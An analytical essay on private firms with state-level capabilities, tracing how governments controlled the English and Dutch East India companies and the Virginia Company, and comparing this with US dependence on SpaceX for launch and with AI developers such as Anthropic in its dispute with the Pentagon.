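# Private Firms with State-Level Capabilities: Chartered Companies, Space Launch, Cyber-Offence Vendors and AI Developers

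## What a state-level capability is, and what it means to control one

Some private firms have held powers usually associated with governments. European trading companies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries kept armies and ruled territory in Asia. SpaceX, an American rocket company, carried close to 80 per cent of the mass launched to orbit worldwide in 2025, according to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026). Other firms sell governments the means to break into phones abroad, and a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. Governments have tried to control such firms in many ways, including fixed-term charters, export rules, blacklists and outright takeover.

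A state-level capability is a capacity that affects war, intelligence, public order or foreign policy and that, until the firm acquired it, only governments had or only governments could authorise. The definition includes authorisation to cover the older cases. Governments were not alone in having armies when the trading companies raised theirs, but European governments, unlike private persons, could make private force lawful. Thomson, in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, argues that the state's monopoly on violence is a modern arrangement, and a review of the book, *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), dates it to about 1900. For some six centuries before that, states accepted mercenaries, pirates and merchant companies with their own forces as part of the international order.

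### Capacity, authority and the freedom to decide

The capacity to do something, the legal authority to do it, and the freedom to decide when it happens are separate, and a firm can have any one without the others. Describing firms as "as powerful as states" conflates the three. A company that writes phone-hacking software has the capacity, but it would commit a crime if it hacked anyone on its own account, and its customers choose the targets. A trading company has the authority once a crown grants it the right to wage war overseas, even if it does not yet own a ship. The only maker of a small part in an army's new weapon can decide when the weapon enters service, though it could neither build the weapon nor lawfully fire it.

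The website E-IR describes privateers as private ships that carried out authorised violence at sea. They show how much the legal element can matter by itself, because the same crew would have been pirates without the authorisation.

The US government has drawn a similar line for its own contractors. In a 2011 policy letter, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which guides federal purchasing, told agencies to reserve "inherently governmental" functions for federal employees and gave two tests for identifying them. The first covers work that is governmental by its nature, however little judgement it takes, such as arresting a person or representing the country in an intergovernmental body. The second covers work that commits the government to one course of action when others are open and no existing policy narrows the choice. A contractor may still use judgement, provided that an official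 can override the result. The Office's list of reserved functions includes combat, the command of troops, foreign policy and the direction of intelligence operations.

Asking who can override whom is a good way to find out who is really free to decide. But the policy letter covers only work that firms do for the government under contract, which leaves out a firm that develops a capability independently and then sells access on its own terms.

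The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was of that kind. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had the capacity and the department assumed it had the legal authority, so the remaining dispute was over who decides how the models are used.

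A firm needs separate treatment from other government suppliers when it has both the capacity and a real share of that freedom, whether or not it also has legal authority.

### What falls outside the definition

A large firm does not necessarily have a state-level capability. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, point out that Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations above the GDP of many small countries. But this compares a stock of wealth with a single year's output, and a large enough supermarket chain would also meet the test. A monopoly, which is defined only by the number of sellers, is not enough either, since the only seller of table salt has no state-level capability. Nor is a monopoly necessary, because several AI developers can have such a capability at the same time and compete hard with each other.

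Private military contracting comes closer to a state-level capability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes private military and security companies as businesses that provide services such as armed guarding, the operation of weapons systems, prisoner detention and the training of local forces. Most of this is labour the hiring government could supply from its own ranks, under instructions it writes. The distinction between hired labour and a government function is less clear when nobody can write the instructions in advance. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy warned that security work in a volatile, high-risk place may be inherently governmental for that reason.

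Ordinary arms manufacturers are a harder case. If a company builds missiles and sells them only to its own government, its product qualifies as a state-level capability, because missiles affect war and nobody could lawfully field them without a government's permission. But the company has no say over the missiles after delivery, and if it refuses the next contract, the government can still fire those it already has. The company's control is therefore weak, which puts it outside the definition, or at most at its edge. It would fall within the definition if every launch needed targeting data or a software key that the company supplied on the day, because its refusal could then prevent launches during a war.

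A large bank fails the test for another reason. Lending and deposit-taking were private trades long before governments supervised them. A banking licence permits a firm to carry on such a trade but doesn't transfer a function of government, as a commission to wage war does. (A private bank that issued the national currency would be a closer call.) A government can still depend heavily on a firm that has no state-level capability. It will do a great deal to rescue a large bank, for example, whose collapse could bring crowds on to the streets.

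### Four routes to the same position

A crown or parliament created each chartered company, gave it exclusive trading rights and delegated state powers to it, such as making treaties, administering justice and waging war. These firms held all three elements at once, which no later kind of firm has done. The historian Philip Stern uses the term "company-state" for a trading company that also governed, taxed, judged and fought.

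Private firms acquired the capability for space launch through outsourcing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 dates from a time when space activity was, as Marcuzzi and Terzi put it, a government monopoly. The United States later chose to rely on private launchers for access to orbit, giving up much of its own means of getting there even though it still needed that access. The supplier has no authority over war or diplomacy, but it owns the rockets and satellites and can refuse to provide them.

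Cyber-offence vendors sell a state-level capability as a product to governments that could not have developed it themselves. Breaking into a foreign official's phone, for example, used to take a capable intelligence service. The customer supplies whatever legal authority there is and chooses whom to spy on. The vendor chooses its customers and can cut them off.

AI companies developed their capability privately, although the research began in publicly funded universities. By 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models tracked by Stanford's AI Index, according to Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). Money explains much of the shift. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that only a handful of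 companies can afford the data and hardware for a frontier model. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI companies themselves as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments.

The definition fits AI developers less well than it fits rocket companies, because no government had a frontier model before they did. But some of the work these models can do, such as sifting the communications of a whole population, used to require a government's resources.

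### Why governments find these firms hard to restrain

The political economist Susan Strange distinguished relational power from structural power. Relational power is the ability to make someone do what they would rather not do, as when a firm gets a regulation dropped. Structural power is the ability to set the framework in which everyone else has to act, or "the power to decide how things shall be done", as Strange put it in her 1988 book (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). A firm has structural power when its rockets, software or terms of service determine what others can attempt, and it can have this power without winning any particular argument.

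Strange argued that structural power comes from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Marcuzzi and Terzi find SpaceX strong in all four because it controls access to orbit, learns from every flight, runs communications that armies use, and attracts capital for further development. A large bank also has structural power, through credit, which is another reason not to treat the term as a synonym for state-level capability.

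Structural power is harder to apply as an idea when a firm faces its own home government. In 1988 Strange argued that the United States had not lost its dominance, and she counted "the corporations dependent upon it" on the American side. She concentrated on authority passing from states to markets and firms only later, in *The Retreat of the State* (1996). A company's structural power may therefore add to its home government's power or reduce it, depending on the case.

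*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of six essays on technology billionaires, contains the same disagreement. Alina Utrata argues that technology firms have a new kind of hold over governments because they can switch off a computer system that a state relies on without first persuading any official. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler answer that rivalry between the United States and China has pulled technology companies into national strategy and made them more reliant on governments. Both arguments can be true of the same firm at different times, even weeks apart.

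A government depends on a firm, in the sense that matters for control, when it could not replace what the firm supplies in the time available. A substitute that takes five years to arrive is no help in a crisis next month. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy told agencies to be able to continue critical operations with their own staff or another contractor if a supplier defaulted. A dispute in 2025 showed the US government the risk of falling short of that standard. President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which according to Marcuzzi and Terzi would effectively have cut the government off from the International Space Station.

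Forbearance is a government's choice not to restrain a firm because it fears losing ground to a rival state. A forbearing government could act, and may have several suppliers to choose from, whereas a dependent government needs the firm too much to restrain it. Chesterman sees forbearance in AI policy. Outside the European Union, states have been wary of new laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere.

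Forbearance is hard to prove, however, because governments also leave firms alone when they see no harm yet or when the people in charge profit. Marcuzzi and Terzi make forbearance central to their history of the East India companies, yet they also report that nearly a quarter of British MPs held East India Company stock when Parliament rejected a Crown takeover in the 1690s. Concern for the share price may have influenced that vote more than fear of the Dutch did.

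### The controls, and four questions for judging them

To control a state-level capability is to change, on purpose, what the firm can do, what it may lawfully do, or what it gets to decide. Governments have used these means:

- Charter: a crown or parliament grants exclusive rights and delegated powers, often for a fixed term, and can bargain again at renewal.
- Licence: the law forbids an activity without permission, to which the government can attach conditions and which it can withdraw.
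- Export control: a firm needs government permission before it sends listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners.
- Buying power: the government writes conditions into its contracts, or pays to keep a second supplier alive.
- Blacklist: the US Commerce Department's Entity List cuts foreign parties off from American goods and technology unless the supplier has a licence, and a supply-chain risk designation shuts a supplier out of US defence work.
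- Lawsuit: a government, a rival or a victim asks a court to stop the conduct or award damages.
- Nationalisation: the state takes over the firm, or the assets and powers that matter.
- Partial public ownership: the state takes a minority stake, a special share or a board seat, and leaves daily management alone.

Governments sometimes use these tools against targets they were not designed for. The supply-chain risk label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments, but the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic, an American firm, after a dispute over terms of use (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). Courts have split over the result. A federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, August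 2026). In September, an appeals court upheld the firm's exclusion from military contracts on a separate legal basis (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Other tools of control are unavailable when a government needs them. Erin Lockwood's essay for Atal and colleagues quotes a senior Pentagon official on the interruption of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for Ukrainian forces in autumn 2022. Officials held a series of meetings about what to do but found no breach of contract that they could hold against Elon Musk.

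Four questions allow a comparison between means as different as a royal charter and a lawsuit:

1. Did the firm's conduct or capability change as the government intended?
2. Did that happen before or after serious harm?
3. Did the change last when the firm restructured, moved or lobbied?
4. What did the control cost the state's own capability?

A control can affect conduct without reducing a firm's capability. The Pentagon's restrictions limit the use of Claude by the armed forces and by contractors on Pentagon work, but Anthropic keeps its models. A firm may also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the control, such as losing a customer or facing a better rival, so a change that follows a new rule is only weak evidence that the rule caused it.

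Timing matters because of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980 and Chesterman applies to AI. Control would be easy early on, when nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it, but has become expensive and difficult by the time the harm is plain. Marcuzzi and Terzi find that governments tended to act against the chartered companies only when the consequences of inaction had become politically hard to ignore. Their finding deserves weight, but they draw it from companies whose privileges ended in bankruptcy, takeover or forced sale. Cases where an early rule prevented a disaster are easy to miss because they leave historians no disaster to write about.

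Whether a change lasts depends largely on what else the firm can do. Singh and Reuel note that AI companies can, for example, relocate to evade oversight, deter regulation by threatening to leave, or lobby for international rules that weaken national ones. A firm that complies with a new law for a few years may simply not have found a way around it yet.

These firms differ from a polluting factory or a price-fixing cartel mainly in how much a state can harm itself by controlling them. Singh and Reuel stress that states and AI companies strengthen each other as well as fight. A government that cripples its only launch company also loses its own way to orbit. Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude that governments racing a rival are unlikely to sustain any control that makes their own national champion less competitive. They see more promise in measures that reduce the state's dependence without weakening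 the firm, such as keeping a second supplier in business, even where the spare capacity is expensive.

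## Chartered companies: power delegated by the state

European rulers chartered trading companies largely because Asia was so far away. A voyage took about five months each way, too long for any ministry to direct a war or negotiate a treaty from home, and a charter passed that work and its expense to merchants. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on 31 December 1600. The States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, chartered a rival, the Dutch East India Company (VOC), on 20 March 1602.

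### What the charters granted

Elizabeth's charter was fairly modest. According to *The Constitution of the First English East India Company*, it gave the London merchants the sole English right to trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan for fifteen years, except in places that a friendly Christian ruler already held. Other English traders who went there without the Company's permission risked prison and losing their ships and cargo. The Company could make by-laws and enforce them with fines or imprisonment, within the limits of English law. It could send out six armed ships and six smaller vessels a year even when the government was holding other shipping in port, unless the queen needed them. She could cancel the grant on two years' notice if the trade was unprofitable to the realm, and she promised another fifteen years if the trade did well.

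Most of the Company's powers to make treaties, govern territory and wage war came after this first charter, although Marcuzzi and Terzi date them to it. Srivastava (2022) traces the later grants in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. In 1661 Charles II let the Company raise its own forces, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 he gave it Bombay with "absolute Dominion, and Sovereignty", and in 1677 he allowed it to mint money. James II added courts of justice in 1686, in a grant catalogued as *Copy Letters Patent of James II confirming former charters*.

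The VOC had more power from the start. *The Rise of the Company-State* recounts that state officials compelled several smaller firms to merge into it. Article 35 of its charter alone gave it rights that normally belonged to a state: it could make agreements with Asian rulers in the name of the States General, build forts, appoint governors, keep troops and install judges (*A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*, Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009). *The Constitution of the First English East India Company* says the VOC could also coin money and make war, but the charter's clauses on Asia mention neither. With forts, troops and treaty powers, the company could probably fight without a clause authorising it.

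| Power | English charter, 1600 | Later English charters | Dutch charter, 1602 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 15 years | Continued | 21 years |
| Forts and territory | No express grant | Bombay, 1669 | Forts, by agreement with local rulers |
| Courts | Fines and prison for breaking by-laws | Courts of justice, 1686 | Judges and law officers |
| Coinage | No express grant | 1677 | No express grant |
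| Treaties | No express grant | Peace with non-Christian rulers, 1661 | In the name of the States General |
| War | Armed ships for defence | Own forces and commanders, 1661 | Troops, with no express right to start a war |

The Dutch state also supervised its company more closely. Governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the VOC, and the VOC had to submit the names of its governors and officers for approval. When the directors could not agree on an important matter, the States General decided it. The charter called for a public audit every ten years, after which investors could withdraw their money. The state put its licence fee back into the business, so it shared the profits and the risks. Unlike Elizabeth, however, it could not use its company's ships, cannon or ammunition without the company's consent.

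### The companies at their largest

The VOC, the first of these companies to grow large, had about 50,000 employees by the mid-1600s, according to World History Encyclopedia. Its ships made nearly 5,000 voyages to Asia before it was dissolved in 1799. Its share of European shipping around the Cape of Good Hope peaked in the 1710s.

The English company became a land power after 1757, when it won the battle of Plassey and gained control of Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Srivastava puts the population it then taxed at 10 million, twice that of England. In 1769 Robert Clive, who had won at Plassey, told Parliament that the Company had 20 million subjects, an army of 50,000 and revenue of five to six million pounds a year. Clive had good reason to make Bengal sound valuable, but the Company's power did grow, and by 1800 its forces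 were larger than England's.

The English share of Asian trade rose from a quarter in 1650 to a third in 1780 and two-thirds in 1820. The 1820 figure overstates the Company's share, because the Company had lost its Indian monopoly by then and private British merchants were trading beside it.

### From privilege to right

In the early years the legal position was reasonably clear. In 1683 and 1684 the Company defended its monopoly in court against Thomas Sandys, a merchant who traded in its territory without a licence (an "interloper"). It won, but the court based the monopoly on the king's authority over trade, war and peace. However, the court also warned, borrowing from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, that long possession would "in time give a right".

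Srivastava studied when the Company began to think it had such a right, using the records of all 16,740 meetings its directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795. The British Library had only recently allowed researchers to photograph these records. The directors met three times a week and the shareholders every quarter. Srivastava counted the agenda items in which the Company's sovereign authority came up. Few people yet used the word "sovereignty" in a settled sense, so Srivastava also looked for claims about "rights".

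Between 1750 and 1775 the count rose around peace agreements with the French and the Dutch, rose again when the Company took over Bengal's taxes, and peaked in 1773, when Parliament legislated. Srivastava explains this by saying that "war awakens sovereigns". Peace negotiators have to say what their side is entitled to keep, and the Company's negotiators came to speak for a power in its own right. The wording of petitions also changed. In 1698 the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company, but in 1772 they spoke only of rights. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the Company, later claimed that its authority over the city of Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from any Act of Parliament.

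The change was less sudden than this suggests. *An Account of Some Transactions in the Honourable House of Commons*, a pamphlet of 1693, prints a reply in which the directors, 65 years before Plassey, claimed as real a right to their Indian forts and towns as to their warehouses in England. But they still traced that right to a royal grant, as the owner of an English manor might, and Clive and Hastings did not. The word "privileges" also reappears in a petition of 1783. The count peaks when Parliament was threatening the Company's powers, so some of the language may have been a bargaining position. The minutes show that the claim was made in London as well as by soldiers in India, though they cannot establish what the directors privately believed. Where the claim was made matters for control because directors who think they own a power will treat new conditions on it as confiscation.

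### Renewal as a bargain, 1692 to 1709

When a charter expires, the company needs the government to renew it. Marcuzzi and Terzi see this as the main check on the companies, since the state could extract concessions at each renewal without an outside regulator. The power to cancel a charter early ought to give a government similar leverage. The English Crown tried to use that power in the 1690s, and the 1693 pamphlet records the outcome.

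In February 1692 the House of Commons asked William III to dissolve the Company and create another. The Company promised in writing to accept whatever regulations the King thought proper, and a committee of the Privy Council, the King's body of advisers, drew up 32 proposals. The proposals would have raised the Company's capital to at least £1.5 million, limited each investor to £10,000 of stock, and required the Company to supply the Crown with 500 tons a year of saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder. The joint stock would have ended after 21 years.

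The directors had just promised to submit, but they rejected almost everything of substance. They compared the time limit to making a man plant a great orchard and then remove his trees. This was a fair point about long investments, since they had been fortifying Bencoolen, in Sumatra, for ten or eleven years and expected to continue for another twenty or thirty.

William explained to Parliament that November why he had not ended the charter. He could revoke it, but he had to give three years' notice, a year more than in 1600, and could not let a new company trade in the meantime. A company in its last three years would have little reason to look after the trade, and England might lose it altogether.

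In March 1693 the Company missed the first instalment of a new tax on its stock, which under the tax law put its charters in doubt or voided them outright. This allowed the Crown to set its own terms. In October 1693 it restored all the Company's powers and property, on condition that the Company paid £9,300 in tax by Christmas and accepted any changes the King made before the end of the following September.

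By then the Company had spent heavily to get its way. The bribery scandal is often dated to 1693, when the payments peaked, but the inquiry took place in 1695. A House of Commons committee found that the Company had spent £1,284 on "special service" in 1688 and £80,468 in 1693. Sir Thomas Cook, the Company's governor, had told his colleagues the totals but not who received the money. Cook and four others who had attended the meetings approving the spending were MPs, and the committee chose not to question them.

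Sir Basil Firebrace told a committee of both Houses that he had given a go-between named Bates two notes, worth 5,500 guineas in all, to win over the Duke of Leeds, one of the King's chief ministers. One was payable when the Company got its charter back and the other when a second charter with new regulations passed. Bates swore that he had kept the money himself and that the Duke had refused it, but he returned 4,400 guineas in the week of the hearings. Firebrace also testified that Lord Nottingham, the Secretary of State, had turned down an offer.

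The Commons moved to impeach Leeds, and the Lords passed a bill to imprison Cook and others. The King ended the session before Leeds came to trial, and the charter stayed in force. It is hard to say how far the bribes decided the matter, because William's worry about a gap in the trade would have applied equally to a company that had paid nobody.

Parliament next tried competition by authorising a rival East India company in 1698, whose backers lent the government £2 million. The two companies merged in 1709, which restored the monopoly.

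### Rescue and regulation, 1767 to 1784

The conquest of Bengal gave the state and the Company a country's taxes to argue over. In 1767 the directors maintained that the government had no claim on this revenue. After a parliamentary inquiry the Company agreed to pay £400,000 a year, and Parliament left open who owned Bengal. Two years later the Crown asked the Company to give a royal naval commander a vote on its councils in India. The directors refused, and allowed the officer only to take part in deliberations on making peace and declaring war, and only when the king's forces were involved.

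The annual payments stopped within three years. Srivastava blames corruption, wars and the loss of American tea sales to Dutch smugglers. A banking crisis in 1772 then made the Bank of England reluctant to lend the Company more, so the directors turned to Parliament. Lord North, the prime minister, offered £1.5 million in return for a governor-general in India and closer oversight. The directors replied that they would rather go without the money. The Commons voted by a wide margin that any territory British subjects conquered belonged to the Crown. But North chose not to press the ownership question, and he left the monopoly alone because it was the main way of bringing Indian revenue to Britain.

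The Regulating Act of 1773 gave the governor-general and his council five-year terms and control over Madras and Bombay as well as Bengal. It also created a Supreme Court at Calcutta. The directors had to keep Parliament informed, but *British India* explains that the government supervised the Company without taking power for itself. The Company kept its trade, its army and much of its say over appointments.

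Supervision from London was weak in practice, since a letter and its reply took ten months. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove Hastings, by then governor-general, for imprisoning the ruler of Benares. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October, arguing that removing him would be wrong at so critical a time in the war he was fighting.

Parliament then considered a much stronger measure, the India Bill of 1783, which would have replaced the Company's government with a council appointed by ministers. The Company answered that land it had obtained from Indian rulers by negotiation was its own property, although the state had spent enormous sums defending it. The bill failed in the House of Lords and the ministry fell. The Company had fought the bill hard, but George III had also let peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy,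 so corporate influence alone does not explain the defeat.

William Pitt's India Act of 1784 was milder, and the Company consented to it. It separated the Company's trade from its rule of India and placed that rule under a Board of Control of six privy councillors. The Board's members changed with the government, according to a summary of the *1784 India Act*, so ministers of the day now had a permanent role in Indian policy. The Company kept its charter and its trade, and continued to govern India in its own name.

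The Act also directed the Company not to pursue schemes of conquest, but the Company fought Mysore, in southern India, from 1789 to 1792 and again in 1798 and 1799. By then, according to Banglapedia's *Charter Acts*, the appointment of governors-general from outside the Company had curbed the directors' powers. The state had gained more control over the decision to go to war, but it still went to war with Mysore.

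Parliament also tried Hastings from 1788 to 1795. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, argued that no legitimate government could delegate absolute power. The Lords acquitted Hastings, but Srivastava treats the trial as a turning point because it publicly established that the Company had to answer to Parliament.

### The end of the trading monopolies

From 1793 Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter every twenty years. The 1793 renewal changed little. In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants but left the Company its monopoly of trade with China. In 1833 it ended the China monopoly too, and the Company stopped trading. Courtenay Ilbert notes in *The Government of India* that careful inquiries into the government of India came before both decisions.

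These were the clearest successes of control by charter. Parliament could end the monopoly without losing the goods because other merchants were ready to take over the trade, an advantage William III had lacked. The Company lost its commercial privileges, but nobody was ready to take over the government of India on the same terms, so it kept its state-level capabilities (armies, courts and the power to tax) under the Board of Control until the Crown took over in 1858.

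### Why reform took so long

Many of the MPs who would have had to vote for reform owned Company stock, as their holdings in the 1690s show. Marcuzzi and Terzi add that in the Dutch Republic, family ties bound the political elite to the merchants who ran the VOC, and that reforms failed there for similar reasons. People could also oppose reform out of principle rather than self-interest, sincerely believing that Parliament should not tear up a charter any more than a title deed. Burke defended the Company's chartered rights in the 1760s, long before he prosecuted Hastings.

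The state also depended on the Company's finances. The Company held part of the national debt, and its defenders were calling it a pillar of state finance as early as 1677. Because it borrowed from the Bank of England and the public, the effects of a collapse would have spread well beyond its shareholders. In 1781 the politician Thomas Pownall equated such a collapse with "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire". These financial ties help explain why Parliament rescued the Company in 1773, with conditions, rather than letting it fail.

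Rival powers gave ministers another reason to hold back. England had granted the 1600 charter partly to stop the Dutch from monopolising the spice trade. In 1692 the directors reminded the King, who needed saltpetre for gunpowder, that they had held about 3,000 tons of it when the war with France began. The companies could also make these rivalries worse. The VOC worked against Dutch attempts at reconciliation with Portugal, and for decades it resisted a settlement over its killing of English company employees on Ambon, even though England and the Dutch Republic had common enemies.

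These causes are difficult to separate. The documents are most explicit for 1692, when William's stated fear was an interruption of trade, which points to dependence more than forbearance. The argument from rivalry is plausible for the later period, but a minister who owned stock would also have had good reason to make it.

### Virginia, an early revocation

The Crown revoked the Virginia Company of London's charter in 1624, only eighteen years after James I first granted it. This makes the company a good test of Marcuzzi and Terzi's finding that control came late.

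The Virginia Company was founded to settle part of the North American coast, and later charters gave it the power to govern the colony. Sir Thomas Smythe, who had also been the East India Company's first governor, headed it for about a decade. The Virginia Company never made money. Disease and hunger killed thousands of settlers, and in March 1622 an attack by the Powhatan, whose land the colony was taking, killed about 350 more. By then the company was close to bankruptcy and its shareholders were quarrelling.

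The Privy Council began investigating the Virginia Company in 1623 and asked it to surrender its charter. When the company refused, the Crown's lawyers brought an action of *quo warranto*, which requires a defendant to prove its right to a privilege it holds. The Court of King's Bench ruled against the company in May 1624, and Virginia became a royal colony.

So states sometimes took control before a company had grown too powerful to remove. In Virginia, control still came late for the settlers. More than 6,000 people had sailed there, but about 1,200 were living in the colony in 1625. The Powhatan gained nothing from royal control, since the colony went on taking their land.

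The two companies had similar legal origins, so their charters do not explain why the Virginia Company fell so easily. It had no large army and no hold on the public finances, and the Crown could keep the colony going without it. Removing the East India Company in 1692 would have risked a valuable trade. One failed company is weak evidence for a general rule, but the comparison suggests that a government's dependence on a firm matters more than the firm's age.

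### How well the charter worked

Parliament used the charter more effectively to change the East India Company's commercial privileges than to limit its use of force. It opened the India and China trades as it had wanted to. Limits on force worked much less well, partly because London could not supervise a war by letters that took ten months to arrive, and partly because ministers themselves came to want the territory. The reforms of 1773 and 1784 changed who took part in decisions more than they changed what the Company did.

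Control generally came after serious harm. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people, by some estimates, while the Company was collecting the taxes. Yet the Company's request for money, rather than the famine, gave North the opportunity to intervene in 1772. The charter's timetable forced a review whether or not there was a crisis, which could have prompted earlier action, but Parliament could also let the opportunity pass, as it did at the 1793 renewal.

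The reforms that lasted either gave the state a permanent office inside the system or brought in merchants with their own reasons to defend the change. The Board of Control survived until 1858, and the Company never recovered either of its trading monopolies. By contrast, the annual payment agreed in 1767 stopped within three years, and competition from the rival company of 1698 ended in a merger eleven years later.

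The state lost little capability by controlling the Company through its charter, mostly because Parliament left the Company's armies and administration in place. Parliament took a large risk, however, to keep this one company solvent. In 1773 it also passed the Tea Act, to help the Company sell its surplus tea in America. The colonists responded with the Boston Tea Party, and within ten years Britain had lost thirteen colonies, though tea was only one of several causes.

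## Private space launch: when the state depends on one supplier

Parliament could end the East India Company's trading monopolies because other merchants were ready to take over the trade. The US government has spent about twenty years paying other rocket companies to develop similar alternatives, but in late 2026 it still has only one supplier whose large rockets fly regularly.

### From owning rockets to buying launches

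For most of the space age NASA, the US civil space agency, commissioned its own spacecraft and usually repaid its contractors' costs plus a fee, so contractors lost little by being slow. In 2006 NASA began Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), a programme that paid companies to develop vehicles that they would own and that would carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA signed contracts for cargo deliveries in 2008 and for carrying astronauts in 2014.

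NASA paid fixed prices under the later contracts and released the money as each company reached agreed milestones. Each company therefore had to absorb any overspending and kept any savings. SpaceX also raised more than $10 billion from private investors, but *Europe's Falcon Moment*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that the company would probably have struggled to attract later investment without the efficiency these terms encouraged.

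The armed forces turned to competition later. Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), in 2006, and for most of the next decade it launched nearly all of the Pentagon's large satellites. In 2015 the Air Force certified SpaceX to compete for those missions, bringing in a second supplier to reduce the government's dependence on ULA.

### How reuse and Starlink reinforced each other

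Until SpaceX, launch companies threw away their rockets after one flight, a practice inherited from missile engineering. Marcuzzi and Terzi explain that it lasted for half a century because making a rocket recoverable costs a lot upfront and saves money only on later flights, while high prices kept the number of flights low. Suppose the engineering costs $2 billion and saves $20 million per launch. The company then needs 100 launches to recover its money, which takes ten years at ten launches a year but eight months at 150 a year.

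SpaceX first landed a booster, the large lower stage of its Falcon 9 rocket, in December 2015. Outside customers did not want enough launches to make reusing boosters profitable, so SpaceX became its own customer. In 2019 it began assembling Starlink, an internet network that needs thousands of satellites. Falcon 9 flew 11 times in 2019 and 165 times in 2025, and 122 of the 2025 flights were for Starlink, according to *Goodbye, Falcon 9* (Dinner, 2026). Starlink kept the rockets busy enough to make launches cheap, which in turn made the network affordable.

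Starlink made a profit of about $4.4 billion in 2025, which Marcuzzi and Terzi equate to NASA's entire space operations budget. By their figures, the average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $15,000 in the early 2000s to under $4,000 by 2025. A competitor now needs both a reusable rocket and a steady supply of payloads. It also needs orbits and radio frequencies, which operators obtain on a first-come, first-served basis, and Starlink already runs two-thirds of all active satellites.

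Some economists think launch may be a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. But market leaders have lost their position before, as ULA did. Amazon is building a satellite internet network, Leo, which gives ULA some of the steady demand that Starlink gave SpaceX, if ULA's rockets can fly.

### Market share, then and now

SpaceX carried under 10 per cent of the mass launched to orbit worldwide in 2014 and close to 80 per cent in 2025. In the United States its share reached 94 per cent. Marcuzzi and Terzi compare the worldwide figure with each trading company's share in its best decade. The Portuguese crown's fleet probably had a larger share than SpaceX in the 1570s, before Dutch and English ships began to use the route round the Cape.

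The English company's share of British trade with Asia took some 170 years to rise from a quarter to about two-thirds, and never went higher. SpaceX's share rose by more in eleven years, without a charter to keep competitors out. However, the measures differ (ships' tonnage or trade for the English company, payload mass for SpaceX), and orbit has no inhabitants to tax or conquer. Marcuzzi and Terzi accept this second difference but argue that it affects how a company uses its power more than how it acquires it. For a government that needs launches, the more practical issue is how much it could still put into orbit without SpaceX.

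### If SpaceX stopped flying

The figures for 2025 allow a rough estimate. The shares of mass come from Marcuzzi and Terzi, and the launch counts combine Dinner's figures for Falcon 9 with the Belfer Center's national totals.

| Measure, 2025 | Total | SpaceX | Left without SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass to orbit, worldwide | 100% | Close to 80% | About 20% |
| Mass to orbit, United States | 100% | 94% | 6% |
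| US launches | 179 | 165 | About 14 |
| US launches, excluding Starlink | 57 | 43 | About 14 |

SpaceX's share of the mass launched overstates the government's dependence on the company, because much of that mass is SpaceX's own satellites. Excluding Starlink flights, American companies made about 57 launches in 2025. SpaceX's domestic rivals would have needed to launch four times as often as they did to make all 57, and some of their rockets are too small for the heavier satellites.

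Foreign rockets would help less than their share of worldwide tonnage suggests. If SpaceX carries 80 per cent of the tonnage launched worldwide and 94 per cent of the American total, other American companies carry about 5 per cent of the worldwide total and foreign ones about 15 per cent. China made 91 successful launches in 2025, Russia 17 and Europe 7. The Pentagon would not put a spy satellite on a Chinese rocket, and export rules that Washington tightened in 1999 keep most American commercial satellites off them too.

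Replacing the supplier would take years unless another company already had a working rocket and spare production capacity. Quilty Space, a market research firm, found that established rocket makers typically missed the target date for a new rocket's first flight by two to four years, and that new launch companies average fewer than three flights a year in their first five years (Novelly, 2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*). At that rate, replacing the 43 flights that SpaceX made for other customers would take about fifteen new companies. Marcuzzi and Terzi cite an estimate that SpaceX is about ten years ahead of its competitors.

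Europe has already had a smaller version of this problem. It lost the use of Russia's Soyuz rocket in February 2022, then retired its own Ariane 5 before the successor, Ariane 6, was ready, and for nearly twelve months it could not put a payload into orbit itself. Successful European launches fell from 15 in 2021 to 3 in 2023, and reached only 7 in 2025 even with Ariane 6 flying.

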